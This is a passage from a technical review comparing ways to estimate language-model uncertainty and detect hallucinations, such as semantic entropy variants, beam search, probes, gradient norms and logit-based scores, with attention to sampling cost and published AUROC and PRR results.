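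To correct the estimate, McCabe and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ meanings appear exactly once among the $K$ samples, the observed meanings cover an estimated share $\hat{C}$ of the total probability:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{K}, \qquad \hat{H} = -\sum_{i} \frac{\hat{C} p_i \ln(\hat{C} p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C} p_i)^K}$$

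Multiplying each observed share $p_i$ by the coverage $\hat{C}$ reserves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with this share appears in the sample, so dividing by it gives rare observed meanings more weight to make up for those that were missed. If ten samples form groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the coverage is 0.8 and the entropy estimate rises from 1.09 to 1.42. Dividing the four observed meanings by 0.8 gives an estimate of five meanings in total.

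When all the samples differ, the coverage is zero, so McCabe and colleagues estimate the total with EigV, the soft count of meanings. Otherwise, they take the larger of the two counts. With ten samples, this estimate had a lower squared error than the two other discrete estimators for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA and from 1.68 to 0.80 on a set of biomedical questions that can have several right answers.

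In head-to-head comparisons of AUROC, however, EigV and the corrected count of meanings both detected errors better overall than every version of semantic entropy, including the corrected version, which estimates entropy more accurately.

When a model is confident, the samples mostly repeat each other. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. When the answer was two to four tokens long, 30 to 50% of the samples were exact copies of earlier ones, compared with about 17% for answers of eight tokens or more. A copy is still useful for discrete semantic entropy, because it shows that the answer is common. But a program that can read the token probabilities can calculate how likely an answer is from a single sample, so generating the same answer again adds little information.

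### What more samples bring

How many samples a method needs depends on how it uses them. Duan and colleagues report that SAR reached an AUROC of 0.750 with five generations and kept improving with more, while some other methods got slightly worse. They also compared SentSAR, which adds the agreement between samples to each answer's probability, using only two samples, with older methods using five:

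| Method | Samples | Seconds per question | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, without length normalisation | 5 | 5.28 | 0.692 | 0.657 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 6.78 | 0.673 | 0.634 |
| SentSAR | 2 | 2.64 | 0.708 | 0.685 |

With two samples, SentSAR took less than half the time of semantic entropy and was better at detecting errors. With five, it averaged 0.730 on SciQ and 0.725 on TriviaQA, which was 0.022 and 0.040 higher than with two. These results come from 2023 chat models, and the word-overlap rule for correctness may have favoured SentSAR.

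Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, provide a broader comparison on somewhat newer models. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3.2-3B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small on four datasets. The averages over the twelve combinations, computed from their published scores, are:

| Method | AUROC, two samples | AUROC, five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.677 | 0.765 |
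| Weighted semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.685 | 0.765 |
| Their Bayesian estimate | 0.749 | 0.781 |

Discrete semantic entropy does badly with two samples because it has only two possible values, 0 if they agree and 0.69 if they don't. The Bayesian estimate loses much less, and with two samples it comes within 0.016 of what the other methods reach with five.

### Bayesian estimates and early stopping

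A Bayesian estimate starts from a belief about how the model divides its probability among the possible meanings, and updates it after each sample. The uncertainty score is the average entropy under the updated belief. Suppose there are two possible meanings and every split between them is initially equally plausible. Two samples that agree then give an expected entropy of 0.46, five give 0.35 and ten give 0.25. Discrete semantic entropy is zero in all three cases, although ten matching answers are much stronger evidence than two.

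The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice. Ciosek and colleagues average over the possible numbers, weighting each by how often it occurred in 200 training prompts from the same dataset.

They also use the probabilities of the sampled answers. A meaning's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers that express it. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and only one other meaning is possible, the entropy can't exceed 0.20, but it could reach 0.69 if "Paris" had a probability of 0.3.

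This limit must be the reason the ranking is better with two samples. Two samples either agree or differ, so counting them can't separate one agreeing pair from another. Weighted semantic entropy can't either, because it is zero for every agreeing pair. The limit also makes the method usable with a single sample. It should help less with long answers, whose probabilities are too small to set a useful limit.

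The program also uses the belief to decide when to stop sampling. After each sample, it computes the variance of the entropy under the current belief and draws another sample only if the variance is still above a chosen threshold. (The paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed.) Difficult questions therefore get more samples than questions with a clear answer. On average, the method matched the AUROC of existing semantic entropy estimates with 59% of the samples, or about six instead of ten. With Mistral, it needed an average of at least three samples to beat baselines that don't measure entropy, such as asking the model whether its answer is true.

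The 200 training prompts had 100 saved answers each, which makes 20,000 generations if the program uses them all. A system that saves about four samples per question would need roughly 5,000 questions to make up for them. Early stopping also works against batching, because the program has to check each answer before requesting another. A user can therefore wait longer for six samples in sequence than for ten in one batch. Drawing two or three at a time would be a reasonable compromise.

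The same idea applies to benchmark tests that repeat every item several times. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, stops repeating an item once its estimated score is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned repetitions of each, this removed between 57% and 97% of the trials across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. These percentages don't carry over to estimating uncertainty for one question, because the evaluation was meant to measure a model's performance.

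### Searching for different meanings

Random sampling finds alternative meanings only by chance. Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied, but according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), aggressive sampling settings also add computation and instability.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, search directly for answers with different meanings. Their method, SDLG, starts from one complete answer and replaces a token that matters to its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not.

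To find such replacements, the program gives the NLI model two copies of the answer, which entail each other. It then computes a gradient that shows how each token's vector would have to change for the verdict to become "contradiction". Each possible replacement's score averages three quantities: how strongly the old token affects the verdict, how closely the switch to the new token follows the gradient, and how probable the new token is at that position according to the language model. The program makes the highest-scoring replacement, discards everything after it and has the language model write a new ending. For the next answer, it returns to the original and makes the replacement with the next-highest score.

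Answers produced this way overrepresent unusual meanings, so the program has to correct for how it found them. If $q$ is the probability of producing an answer with SDLG, the estimated probability of a group is:

$$P(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{s_k \in C_i} \frac{P(s_k \mid x)}{q(s_k \mid x)}$$

Under some simplifying assumptions about which token SDLG replaces, the fraction equals the probability the language model gave the new token. If the model gave "Schweitzer" a probability of 0.02, that answer counts one fiftieth as much as an ordinary sample.

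Aichberger and colleagues tested SDLG on four OPT models, a family from 2022, with ten answers per question. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the average AUROCs, computed from the published scores:

| Semantic entropy with | TruthfulQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples, formula of Kuhn and colleagues | 0.452 | 0.736 | 0.806 |
| Random samples, weighted sum | 0.847 | 0.758 | 0.824 |
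| SDLG, weighted sum | 0.921 | 0.758 | 0.831 |

Much of the improvement over the original semantic entropy comes from the formula. When the weighted sum is also applied to random samples, SDLG improves AUROC by 0.074 on TruthfulQA, 0.007 on TriviaQA and nothing on CoQA. On TruthfulQA, an answer counted as correct only if its word overlap with a true reference exceeded its overlap with a false one by 0.5. Few answers probably met this standard, which would make the TruthfulQA figures imprecise.

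The CoQA result is surprising because SDLG found 74% more meanings there than random sampling did after ten answers. The extra meanings may have been so improbable that they hardly affected the entropy after the correction.

SDLG also reuses the part of the answer before the replaced token. Aichberger and colleagues estimate that it needed 15% less computation than random sampling on TruthfulQA, 21% less on TriviaQA and 33% less on CoQA. It adds one forward and one backward pass through the NLI model, which they consider minor compared with generating even one token with a model of several billion parameters. They also report that using one SDLG answer usually detected errors better than using up to ten answers from other methods. If that holds for newer models, needing fewer answers would save far more computation than reusing the beginnings of answers. The method needs the probabilities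 of alternative tokens and a way to make the model continue from an edited answer, and not every commercial service offers both.

### Beam search

Beam search is an older way to generate text that also avoids duplicates. At each step, the program extends a fixed number of partial answers, keeps the most probable extensions and drops the rest. At the end it has $K$ different answers with known probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues use them in place of random samples to measure how far the evaluated answer $s^*$ differs from the alternatives:

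$$U(s^* \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \bigl(1 - g(s^*, s_k)\bigr), \qquad w_k = \frac{P(s_k \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(s_j \mid x)}$$

Beam search returns each answer only once, however likely it is, so the formula weights each answer by its probability, whereas CoCoA takes a plain average.

Suppose a model answers "Mars" with probability 0.70, "Venus" with 0.15, "Jupiter" with 0.10 and "Saturn" with 0.05. If different planets have a similarity of zero, the true average dissimilarity to "Mars" is 0.30. Beam search with three answers returns Mars, Venus and Jupiter, so its estimate is 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, on every run. Three random samples can only give estimates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and they give 0 about a third of the time.

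The beam estimate has no random noise, but it ignores every answer outside the beam. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that it is guaranteed a smaller mean squared error when the beam answers cover more than $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{K})$ of the total probability, which is 0.842 for ten answers. This threshold is too low because they derive it using the largest possible sampling noise, but a guarantee must hold even when the noise is smallest. Suppose ten beam answers cover 0.90 of the probability and all match the evaluated answer, while every answer outside the beam contradicts it. The beam estimate is then wrong by 0.10, while an estimate from ten random samples has a typical error of 0.095. A safe threshold is $K/(K+1)$, or about 0.91 for ten answers. Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met even the lower threshold, so the evidence for beam search comes mainly from the tests.

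Those tests covered the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B on six question-answering datasets. The average PRRs, computed from the published scores, are:

| Uncertainty score | Ten random samples | Ten beam answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average dissimilarity alone | 0.421 | 0.449 |
| Eccentricity | 0.377 | 0.424 |
| CoCoA with the raw product | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.441 | 0.456 |

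Beam search matched or beat random sampling for every model and score in the table, though many of the individual differences are smaller than their error margins. Average dissimilarity with beam answers beat both versions of CoCoA with random samples, so changing how the answers were generated helped at least as much as adding a probability factor to the score. The two changes overlap, however, because the beam weights also use the model's probabilities.

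On TriviaQA with Gemma, beam search did nearly as well with three to five answers as with more. Random sampling improved more slowly and was still behind beam search at fifteen answers. Beam search's advantage depends on answers being short. It became negligible for answers of about seven tokens, where random samples contain fewer duplicates. Fadeeva and colleagues tested only short question answering.

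They say the estimate adds essentially no computation when a system already uses beam search to produce its answers. For a system that uses greedy decoding, a beam of ten requires about as much generation as ten samples, so only a narrower beam would reduce computation.

### Smoothing resampled reasoning

Researchers sometimes want to know which step in a reasoning model's chain of thought settles the answer. They can find out by cutting the chain at many points, generating new continuations from each point, and counting how often each final answer appears. This often takes millions of tokens for a single chain.

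In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied how few continuations are enough. With hundreds of continuations at every point, the distribution of final answers changed smoothly along the chain, except for sudden jumps at a few decisive tokens. Most of the fluctuation seen with fewer continuations was sampling noise, which fell almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations per point. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many continuations.

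Their method uses the smooth stretches to save samples. It looks for the jumps, divides the chain there, and pools the answer counts from neighbouring points within each stretch, giving the nearest points the most weight. Cross-validation on the same samples sets how readily the method detects a jump and how widely it pools. For Llama-3-8B with a cut at every fourth token, five continuations per point with smoothing were as informative as 25 without it, and 30 were as informative as about 100. At 100 continuations per point, smoothing brought no gain.

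The tests used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. At the largest jumps, smoothing was slightly worse than the raw counts, probably because it blurs the change it should locate. Its 90% intervals were also too narrow and contained the true value only 48 to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop the method.

Smoothing saves samples only when there are neighbouring points to pool. Ordinary uncertainty estimation samples every answer from the start of the response, so it has only one point and can't benefit.

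## Can one generation, or none, replace repeated sampling?

Drawing even two samples triples the text a model has to write, because it must also write the answer being evaluated. Looking for signs of uncertainty in the evaluated answer, in its first tokens, or in the question alone takes less compute because it requires no samples. LARS showed that one answer can be enough when a network has learned from thousands of labelled answers to similar questions. The methods below need correctness labels only to tune their settings, if at all.

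### The probability of the most likely answer

The simplest candidate is the raw product of the token probabilities of the greedy answer. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024), Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter call its negative logarithm G-NLL and argue that it has a sound theoretical basis:

$$\text{G-NLL}(x) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln \max_{v} P(v \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}, x)$$

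Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, so each step takes the probability of the most likely token.

The argument for using a single generation builds on proper scoring rules, which grade a forecast against an outcome. Here the forecast is the model's distribution over answers, and the outcome is an answer drawn from the same model. The expected penalty measures how uncertain the model is. If the penalty is the negative log-likelihood, its expected value is the entropy, which takes many samples to estimate. If the penalty is 0 when the drawn answer is the most likely one and 1 otherwise, its expected value is $1 - \max_s P(s \mid x)$. This value depends only on the probability of the most likely answer, and it ranks questions in the same order as that answer's negative log-likelihood. CoCoA's Bayes-risk argument leads to the same quantity when the loss is strict.

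Suppose a model's most likely answer to each of two questions has a probability of 0.6. The first question has one alternative answer, with probability 0.4, and the second has forty alternatives, with probability 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.67 for the first question and 2.15 for the second, but the most likely answer has a negative log-likelihood of 0.51 in both cases. If the truth followed the model's distribution, the most likely answer would be right 60% of the time on both questions, so its negative log-likelihood would be a better guide than entropy to whether it is wrong.

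This advantage disappears if the forty alternatives are rewordings of the top answer. All the probability would then be on one meaning, so semantic entropy would be zero, but G-NLL would still be 0.51. The first version of *CoCoA* makes this objection to all single-answer scores and adds two more. Long answers have such low probabilities that the model's estimates of them are unreliable, and one answer does not show how spread out the alternatives are. The last objection matters less when the aim is to judge one given answer, as the example shows.

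G-NLL is also an approximation, because greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B there is only one. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.3, but the answer that starts with B has probability 0.4. G-NLL is then 1.20 instead of 0.92. This error can only make G-NLL too high, because the greedy answer is never more likely than the most likely answer.

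*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* reports that G-NLL outperformed earlier methods that need considerably more computation. It also warns that sampling the answer, or normalising for length, can make the approximation worse. This may help explain why semantic entropy did worse than the raw product in the CoCoA tests but better than length-normalised scores in the MARS tests.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also describe G-NLL as very efficient and very good in practice, but Schweighofer worked on both papers, so their assessment isn't independent. G-NLL isn't normalised for length, so it rises with every token. Some of its success may therefore come from long answers being wrong more often, as they were in RAGTruth.

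### Probes on the model's activations

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a vector of numbers called a hidden state or activation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), by Kossen and colleagues, showed that the hidden states from a single generation contain information about how much the model's answers would vary in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses a linear probe, about the simplest predictor there is, to extract it:

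$$\hat{u} = \mathbf{w}^{\top} \mathbf{h} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat{u}$ tracks semantic entropy. Training still requires several sampled answers per question. After that, the probe requires only the evaluated answer and a few thousand multiplications, which take almost no time.

Training a probe on semantic entropy requires no reference answers. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes generalised better to new tasks than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. A plausible reason is that hidden states reflect how consistently the model would give the same answer, while the truth of the answer also depends on the world. A probe trained on correctness may partly learn which subjects in its training set are hard. But a probe trained to predict semantic entropy will, like semantic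 entropy itself, tend to give low uncertainty scores to errors that the model repeats in every sample.

A linear probe gives one number for the whole answer. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to spans, the parts of an answer that each make one claim. In "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", only the year is wrong (she shared the physics prize in 1903), so a useful estimate should single out "1901".

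To make the training labels, Zhang and colleagues had a model write one greedy answer and 20 random samples for each question. A second language model split the greedy answer into claims and judged whether each sample supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is the share of contradictions among the samples that take a position:

$$u^{*} = \frac{n_{\text{con}}}{n_{\text{sup}} + n_{\text{con}}}$$

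If 12 of the 20 samples give a year for the prize and 9 of those contradict "1901", the label is 0.75. The probe learns to predict these labels from hidden states. For Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, it averages the hidden states of layers 22, 24 and 26, which carried the most information about uncertainty in a preliminary test. A network with 25 million parameters then finds up to 32 spans and gives each an uncertainty score between 0 and 1.

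Zhang and colleagues tested the result in two ways. One compares the scores with labels from new samples, and the other with the verdicts of human annotators who judged whether 2,000 spans were factually correct. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

| Method | AUROC, labels from samples | PRR, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| SPANUQ | 0.939 | 0.587 |
| Simpler probe, given the correct spans | 0.881 | 0.470 |
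| Token entropy | 0.603 | 0.254 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares the answer with ten samples) | 0.808 | 0.184 |

The first column favours SPANUQ, because it was trained to predict the same quantity that the test measures. The human labels in the second column are better evidence, and there SelfCheckGPT falls behind token entropy, despite being well ahead of it in the first. SPANUQ leads in both columns, and rejecting the 20% of spans it scored as most uncertain reduced the share of factual errors from 18.6% to 10.5%.

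The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, though. SelfCheckGPT gives one score per answer, and Zhang and colleagues assigned that score to every span in the answer, so it could not distinguish the wrong year from the correct nationality. Checking each claim against ten samples, much as the labelling procedure does with twenty, would have been a stronger baseline.

SPANUQ also has a low calibration error of 0.013, but this apparently measures agreement with the labels derived from samples. A score of 0.8 would then mean that, among the samples that either support or contradict the claim, about 80% contradict it, not that the claim has an 80% chance of being wrong. Of the spans with high labels, 22.3% were correct.

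The probe adds less than 3% to the time of a forward pass, but its training data requires about 350,000 generations (20 samples for each of about 17,500 questions) and about five million verdicts from the second model on 256,000 spans. A system that would otherwise draw ten samples per question has to answer about 35,000 questions before the probe saves as many generations as its training used. Each model also needs its own probe. The five that Zhang and colleagues trained had AUROCs between 0.908 and 0.944 on the labels derived from samples.

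### Gradient norms

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* needs neither samples nor training. Its starting point is that training data determines some of a model's predictions firmly and others only loosely. If a small change to the model's weights would greatly change the probability of an answer, the data probably hasn't settled that answer. The gradient $\mathbf{g}$, which a program obtains from one backward pass through the model, measures this sensitivity for every weight at once. With $p$ as the average probability of the answer's tokens and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the weights $\theta$, meaning the uncertainty that training leaves in them, the approximation is:

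$$\text{Var}_{\theta}[p] \approx \mathbf{g}^{\top} \Sigma\, \mathbf{g} \approx \sigma^2 \lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert^2$$

The first step treats the probability as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. The second, more drastic step assumes that all the weights are equally uncertain and independent of one another. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that a better estimate of $\Sigma$ would require the training data, which is rarely available, and that substitute data can distort the result. In a test with a small text classifier, the ranking under the equal-variance assumption had a correlation of 0.979 with the ranking from the full data, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for estimates from texts on a single subject.

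The squared norm measures uncertainty that more training data could remove. For questions with several defensible answers, the method adds a second quantity, the average of $p_l(1 - p_l)$ over the tokens, where $p_l$ is the probability of token $l$. Each token's term is highest at a probability of 0.5 and, oddly, is the same at 0.1 as at 0.9, although this should matter little when the model usually picks likely tokens.

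The average AUROCs over four models were:

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Average of $p_l(1 - p_l)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The combined score did best on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions that sampling tends to miss, but 0.63 is still a weak result. Most of that performance comes from $p_l(1 - p_l)$, which needs only probabilities the model has already computed. The backward pass adds 0.03 on TruthfulQA and 0.01 on TriviaQA, where the gain isn't statistically significant.

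The baseline is also unusually weak. Semantic entropy reached only 0.55 on TriviaQA here, compared with about 0.8 in most of the other tests. Something about the models, prompts or labels must have lowered its score, so outscoring it in this table is poor evidence that gradients can replace samples.

The speed-up of 46 to 107 times comes from tests on TruthfulQA questions with one H100 GPU, and it excludes the time needed to generate the answer being evaluated. A backward pass also needs memory for gradients and intermediate results that ordinary text generation doesn't need. Programs for serving language models generally don't support backward passes, so a company would have to run the model differently to get the estimate.

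Gradient norms can't be compared between models, because $\sigma^2$ is unknown and differs between them. A classifier trained on three models to predict correctness from the two quantities did no better than chance on the fourth, and the relation between gradient norm and correctness was sometimes reversed.

### CoCoA without samples

CoCoA multiplies the evaluated answer's uncertainty by the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. A probe could probably predict this dissimilarity from hidden states, since SPANUQ predicts something very similar for single claims. In diffusion language models, computing a substitute for the dissimilarity requires no training.

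A diffusion language model starts from a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, working on many positions at once. At every step, the program can read off the model's current best guess for the whole text. These drafts, $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_T$, come with the evaluated answer. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, use them in place of samples. Two of the team, Panov and Shelmanov, also developed CoCoA. They call the result D-CoCoA:

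$$\text{D-CoCoA}(s^* \mid x) = u(s^* \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( 1 - g(\tilde{s}_t, s^*) \bigr)$$

If a model produces four successive drafts, "Lyon" twice and then "Paris" twice, and the two answers have a similarity of 0.1, the average dissimilarity to the final draft is $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.45$. If all four drafts were "Paris", the average would be 0.

The other factor, $u$, needs a new definition because a diffusion model doesn't generate text from left to right and so has no token probabilities of the usual kind. In D-CoCoA-L, the version of the two that requires less computation, $u$ is the average of the tokens' negative log-probabilities, each taken at the step when the model finalizes that token. This version also computes the dissimilarity separately for each block of generated text.

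Vazhentsev and colleagues tested four diffusion models on eight datasets for question answering, translation and summarisation. With LLaDA-1.5, the raw product of ordinary token probabilities had an average PRR of 0.11 and semantic entropy 0.19. Kernel language entropy (KLE), the best published method that compares samples by meaning, reached 0.36. The probability at commitment reached 0.33 without any samples, but the gap between it and KLE varied widely by dataset. KLE scored higher on TriviaQA, at 0.60 against 0.43, while the probability at commitment scored higher on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, at 0.30 against 0.17.

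D-CoCoA-L added about a hundredth as much computing time as the strongest sampling methods, again excluding the time to generate the evaluated answer. On LLaDA-1.5, those methods outperformed it by 2.3%. When Vazhentsev and colleagues added two sampled answers to D-CoCoA-L on this model, it matched the best sampling method, and further samples brought no significant improvement.

Drafts are weaker evidence than samples because each draft depends on the previous one, whereas samples are independent. LLaDA-1.5 answered the multiple-choice questions of MMLU in one step, which left almost nothing to compare, and the dissimilarity between draft and answer had a PRR of −0.05. A theorem in the paper links the average dissimilarity to the model's training loss, but it assumes a perfectly calibrated model and a perfect judge of meaning. Ordinary language models can't use this method because they write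 each token once and never revise it.

### Part of an answer

Waiting for the end of an answer may be unnecessary if the first tokens already show that the model is in trouble. Zhu and colleagues developed Logit Magnitude for this purpose. Logits are the raw numbers that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities. By their description, the score of token $l$ is the length of the vector formed by its $N$ highest logits $z_{l,1}, \dots, z_{l,N}$, with negative values set to zero:

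$$u_l = \sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max(z_{l,n}, 0)^2}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{l \in H} u_l$$

The set $H$ contains the $m$ tokens with the highest scores so far, and $U$ is the uncertainty score for the answer. Generation stops when $H$ has stayed the same for $W$ tokens in a row.

Large logits mean high uncertainty under this score partly because it rises when several candidates are strong. It is 21.2 for logits of 20, 5 and 5, and 32.9 for logits of 20, 19 and 18. But the score also depends on the overall level of the logits, which has no effect on the model's probabilities. Subtracting 5 from every logit in the second example lowers the score to 24.3. Zhu and colleagues argue that this level carries information about the strength of the model's evidence that is lost in the probabilities. If so, that information depends on how the model was trained, and its meaning can change from one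 model to the next.

They tested the method on questions about a supplied text, using ten samples for semantic entropy. For the settings below, the AUROCs were:

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Logit Magnitude with early stopping | MetaUE (question only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, NewsQA | 0.761 | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, emrQA | 0.667 | 0.770 | 0.733 |
| Gemma4-4B, emrQA | 0.671 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

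On the medical records of emrQA, Logit Magnitude clearly beat semantic entropy with both models. On NewsQA with Qwen, semantic entropy and another method based on agreement between samples (0.766) did slightly better than Logit Magnitude, but the standard deviations are about 0.009, so these leads could be noise. With Gemma on NewsQA, LogTokU, an earlier method that also uses logits, did best at 0.711, while semantic entropy reached only 0.612.

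With Qwen, early stopping barely lowered the AUROC, from 0.793 to 0.791 on CoQA and from 0.751 to 0.750 on NewsQA. It also saved few tokens. The average number fell from 19.4 to 16.3 on CoQA, from 15.7 to 11.7 on NewsQA and from 43.3 to 38.2 on emrQA. Replacing ten samples with one answer had already removed about nine tenths of the tokens.

The stopping rule explains part of this. Zhu and colleagues suggest $m = 5$ and $W = 10$ as defaults. With these settings, generation can't stop before the fifteenth token, when many answers are already complete. For emrQA with Qwen, they found that $m$ had to be about 50, which is more than the average answer length, so the score averages all the tokens of most answers.

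The saving also applies only to answers the system rejects, because a user who receives an answer needs all of it. If a system rejects one answer in five, stopping early on CoQA saves 3.1 tokens on each rejected answer, or about 3% of all the tokens it writes. The method would be more useful for long answers, which Zhu and colleagues did not test. Their proof that stopping early does little harm assumes that the remaining tokens would hardly change the estimate, which is not true of a worked solution that goes wrong in its last line.

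Logit Magnitude failed with Llama3 on the medical records. Zhu and colleagues report the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are rejected. The average was 0.552 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.548 for the 8-billion one, compared with 0.600 and 0.602 for self-certainty, a score based on probabilities. For the smaller model, the logits of the best and worst answers were almost the same size. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training with human feedback, which may have made the logits equally large for right and wrong medical answers. They say the latest models don't have this problem, but a user can check a new model only by testing it on labelled answers.

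The choice of baselines leaves the main question partly open. The comparison includes semantic entropy and self-consistency as sampling methods, but not SAR or CoCoA, and its single-answer methods don't include the raw product of token probabilities. For models with 9 to 35 billion parameters, it includes no sampling methods. Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3, so length may have influenced the labels. They also gave no timings.

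### The question alone

MetaUE, from the same paper, predicts the uncertainty score before the model has written anything. An existing text encoder with 2 billion parameters turns the prompt into a vector, and a small network $f$ with two layers turns the vector into a number. Training fits this number to the Logit Magnitude scores $U_i$ of $n$ training prompts $x_i$:

$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( f(x_i) - U_i \bigr)^2$$

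On emrQA, MetaUE beat semantic entropy with both models, even without access to an answer. Some of the difficulty evidently comes from the question or the record, for example when a clinical note is fragmentary or contradicts itself. Training on correctness labels worked better than training on Logit Magnitude scores, so imitating those scores loses some information, though it doesn't require reference answers.

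The encoder generates no tokens, but it still has to read the whole prompt, and it has half as many parameters as the 4-billion-parameter models in the test. With a 500-token prompt and a 20-token answer, running the encoder takes nearly half as much arithmetic as reading the prompt and writing the answer with the larger model. It adds proportionally less delay because it processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. The main saving comes when a system uses the estimate to send a hard question elsewhere without attempting it.

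MetaUE's performance depends heavily on how familiar the questions are. For Qwen, training on CoQA and testing on NewsQA gave an AUROC of 0.715, almost the same as training on NewsQA itself. Training on NewsQA and testing on emrQA gave 0.545, compared with 0.733 after training on emrQA. When Zhu and colleagues applied a network trained on Gemma's scores to Qwen, it lost at most about 0.01, but the loss was larger in the other direction. On NewsQA with Llama3, MetaUE performed much worse than Logit Magnitude, so the prompt alone lacked information that the logits contained.

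An estimate made from the question alone also can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Semantic entropy has the same limitation, but it reflects how much the model's answers vary.

### What the methods require in place of samples

Most of these methods replace the cost of sampling with requirements that a user of a commercial service may be unable to meet:

| Method | Text the model must write | Access to the model | Preparation |
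|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | One greedy answer | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | One answer | Hidden states | Several samples per training question |
| SPANUQ | One answer | Hidden states | 20 samples per training question, and a judge model |
| Gradient norm | One answer | All weights, with a backward pass | None |
| D-CoCoA-L | One answer with its drafts | Probabilities at every step of a diffusion model | None |
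| Logit Magnitude | Part of an answer | Raw logits | Choosing $m$ and $W$, preferably on labelled answers |
| MetaUE | None | Raw logits, during training only | Logit Magnitude scores for many prompts |

G-NLL has the fewest requirements of the methods in the table, and it is the only one that works with an ordinary commercial model that returns only the probabilities of the tokens it chose.

Trained classifiers also depend on their training data. With LLaDA-1.5, two classifiers trained on labelled answers and raw hidden states reached average PRRs of 0.36 and 0.37, as good as the best published sampling method. But Vazhentsev and colleagues tested them on the same kinds of questions as in their training data, and caution that such methods tend to do much worse on other kinds. Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it has no training set, although its results also vary from task to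 task.

None of the replacements for repeated sampling shows what else the model might have said. If seven of ten samples date Curie's physics prize to 1903 and three to 1901, a system can switch to 1903, the majority answer, or show the user both years. A probe that gives "1901" an uncertainty score of 0.81 shows where the error probably is, but doesn't provide another year to check.
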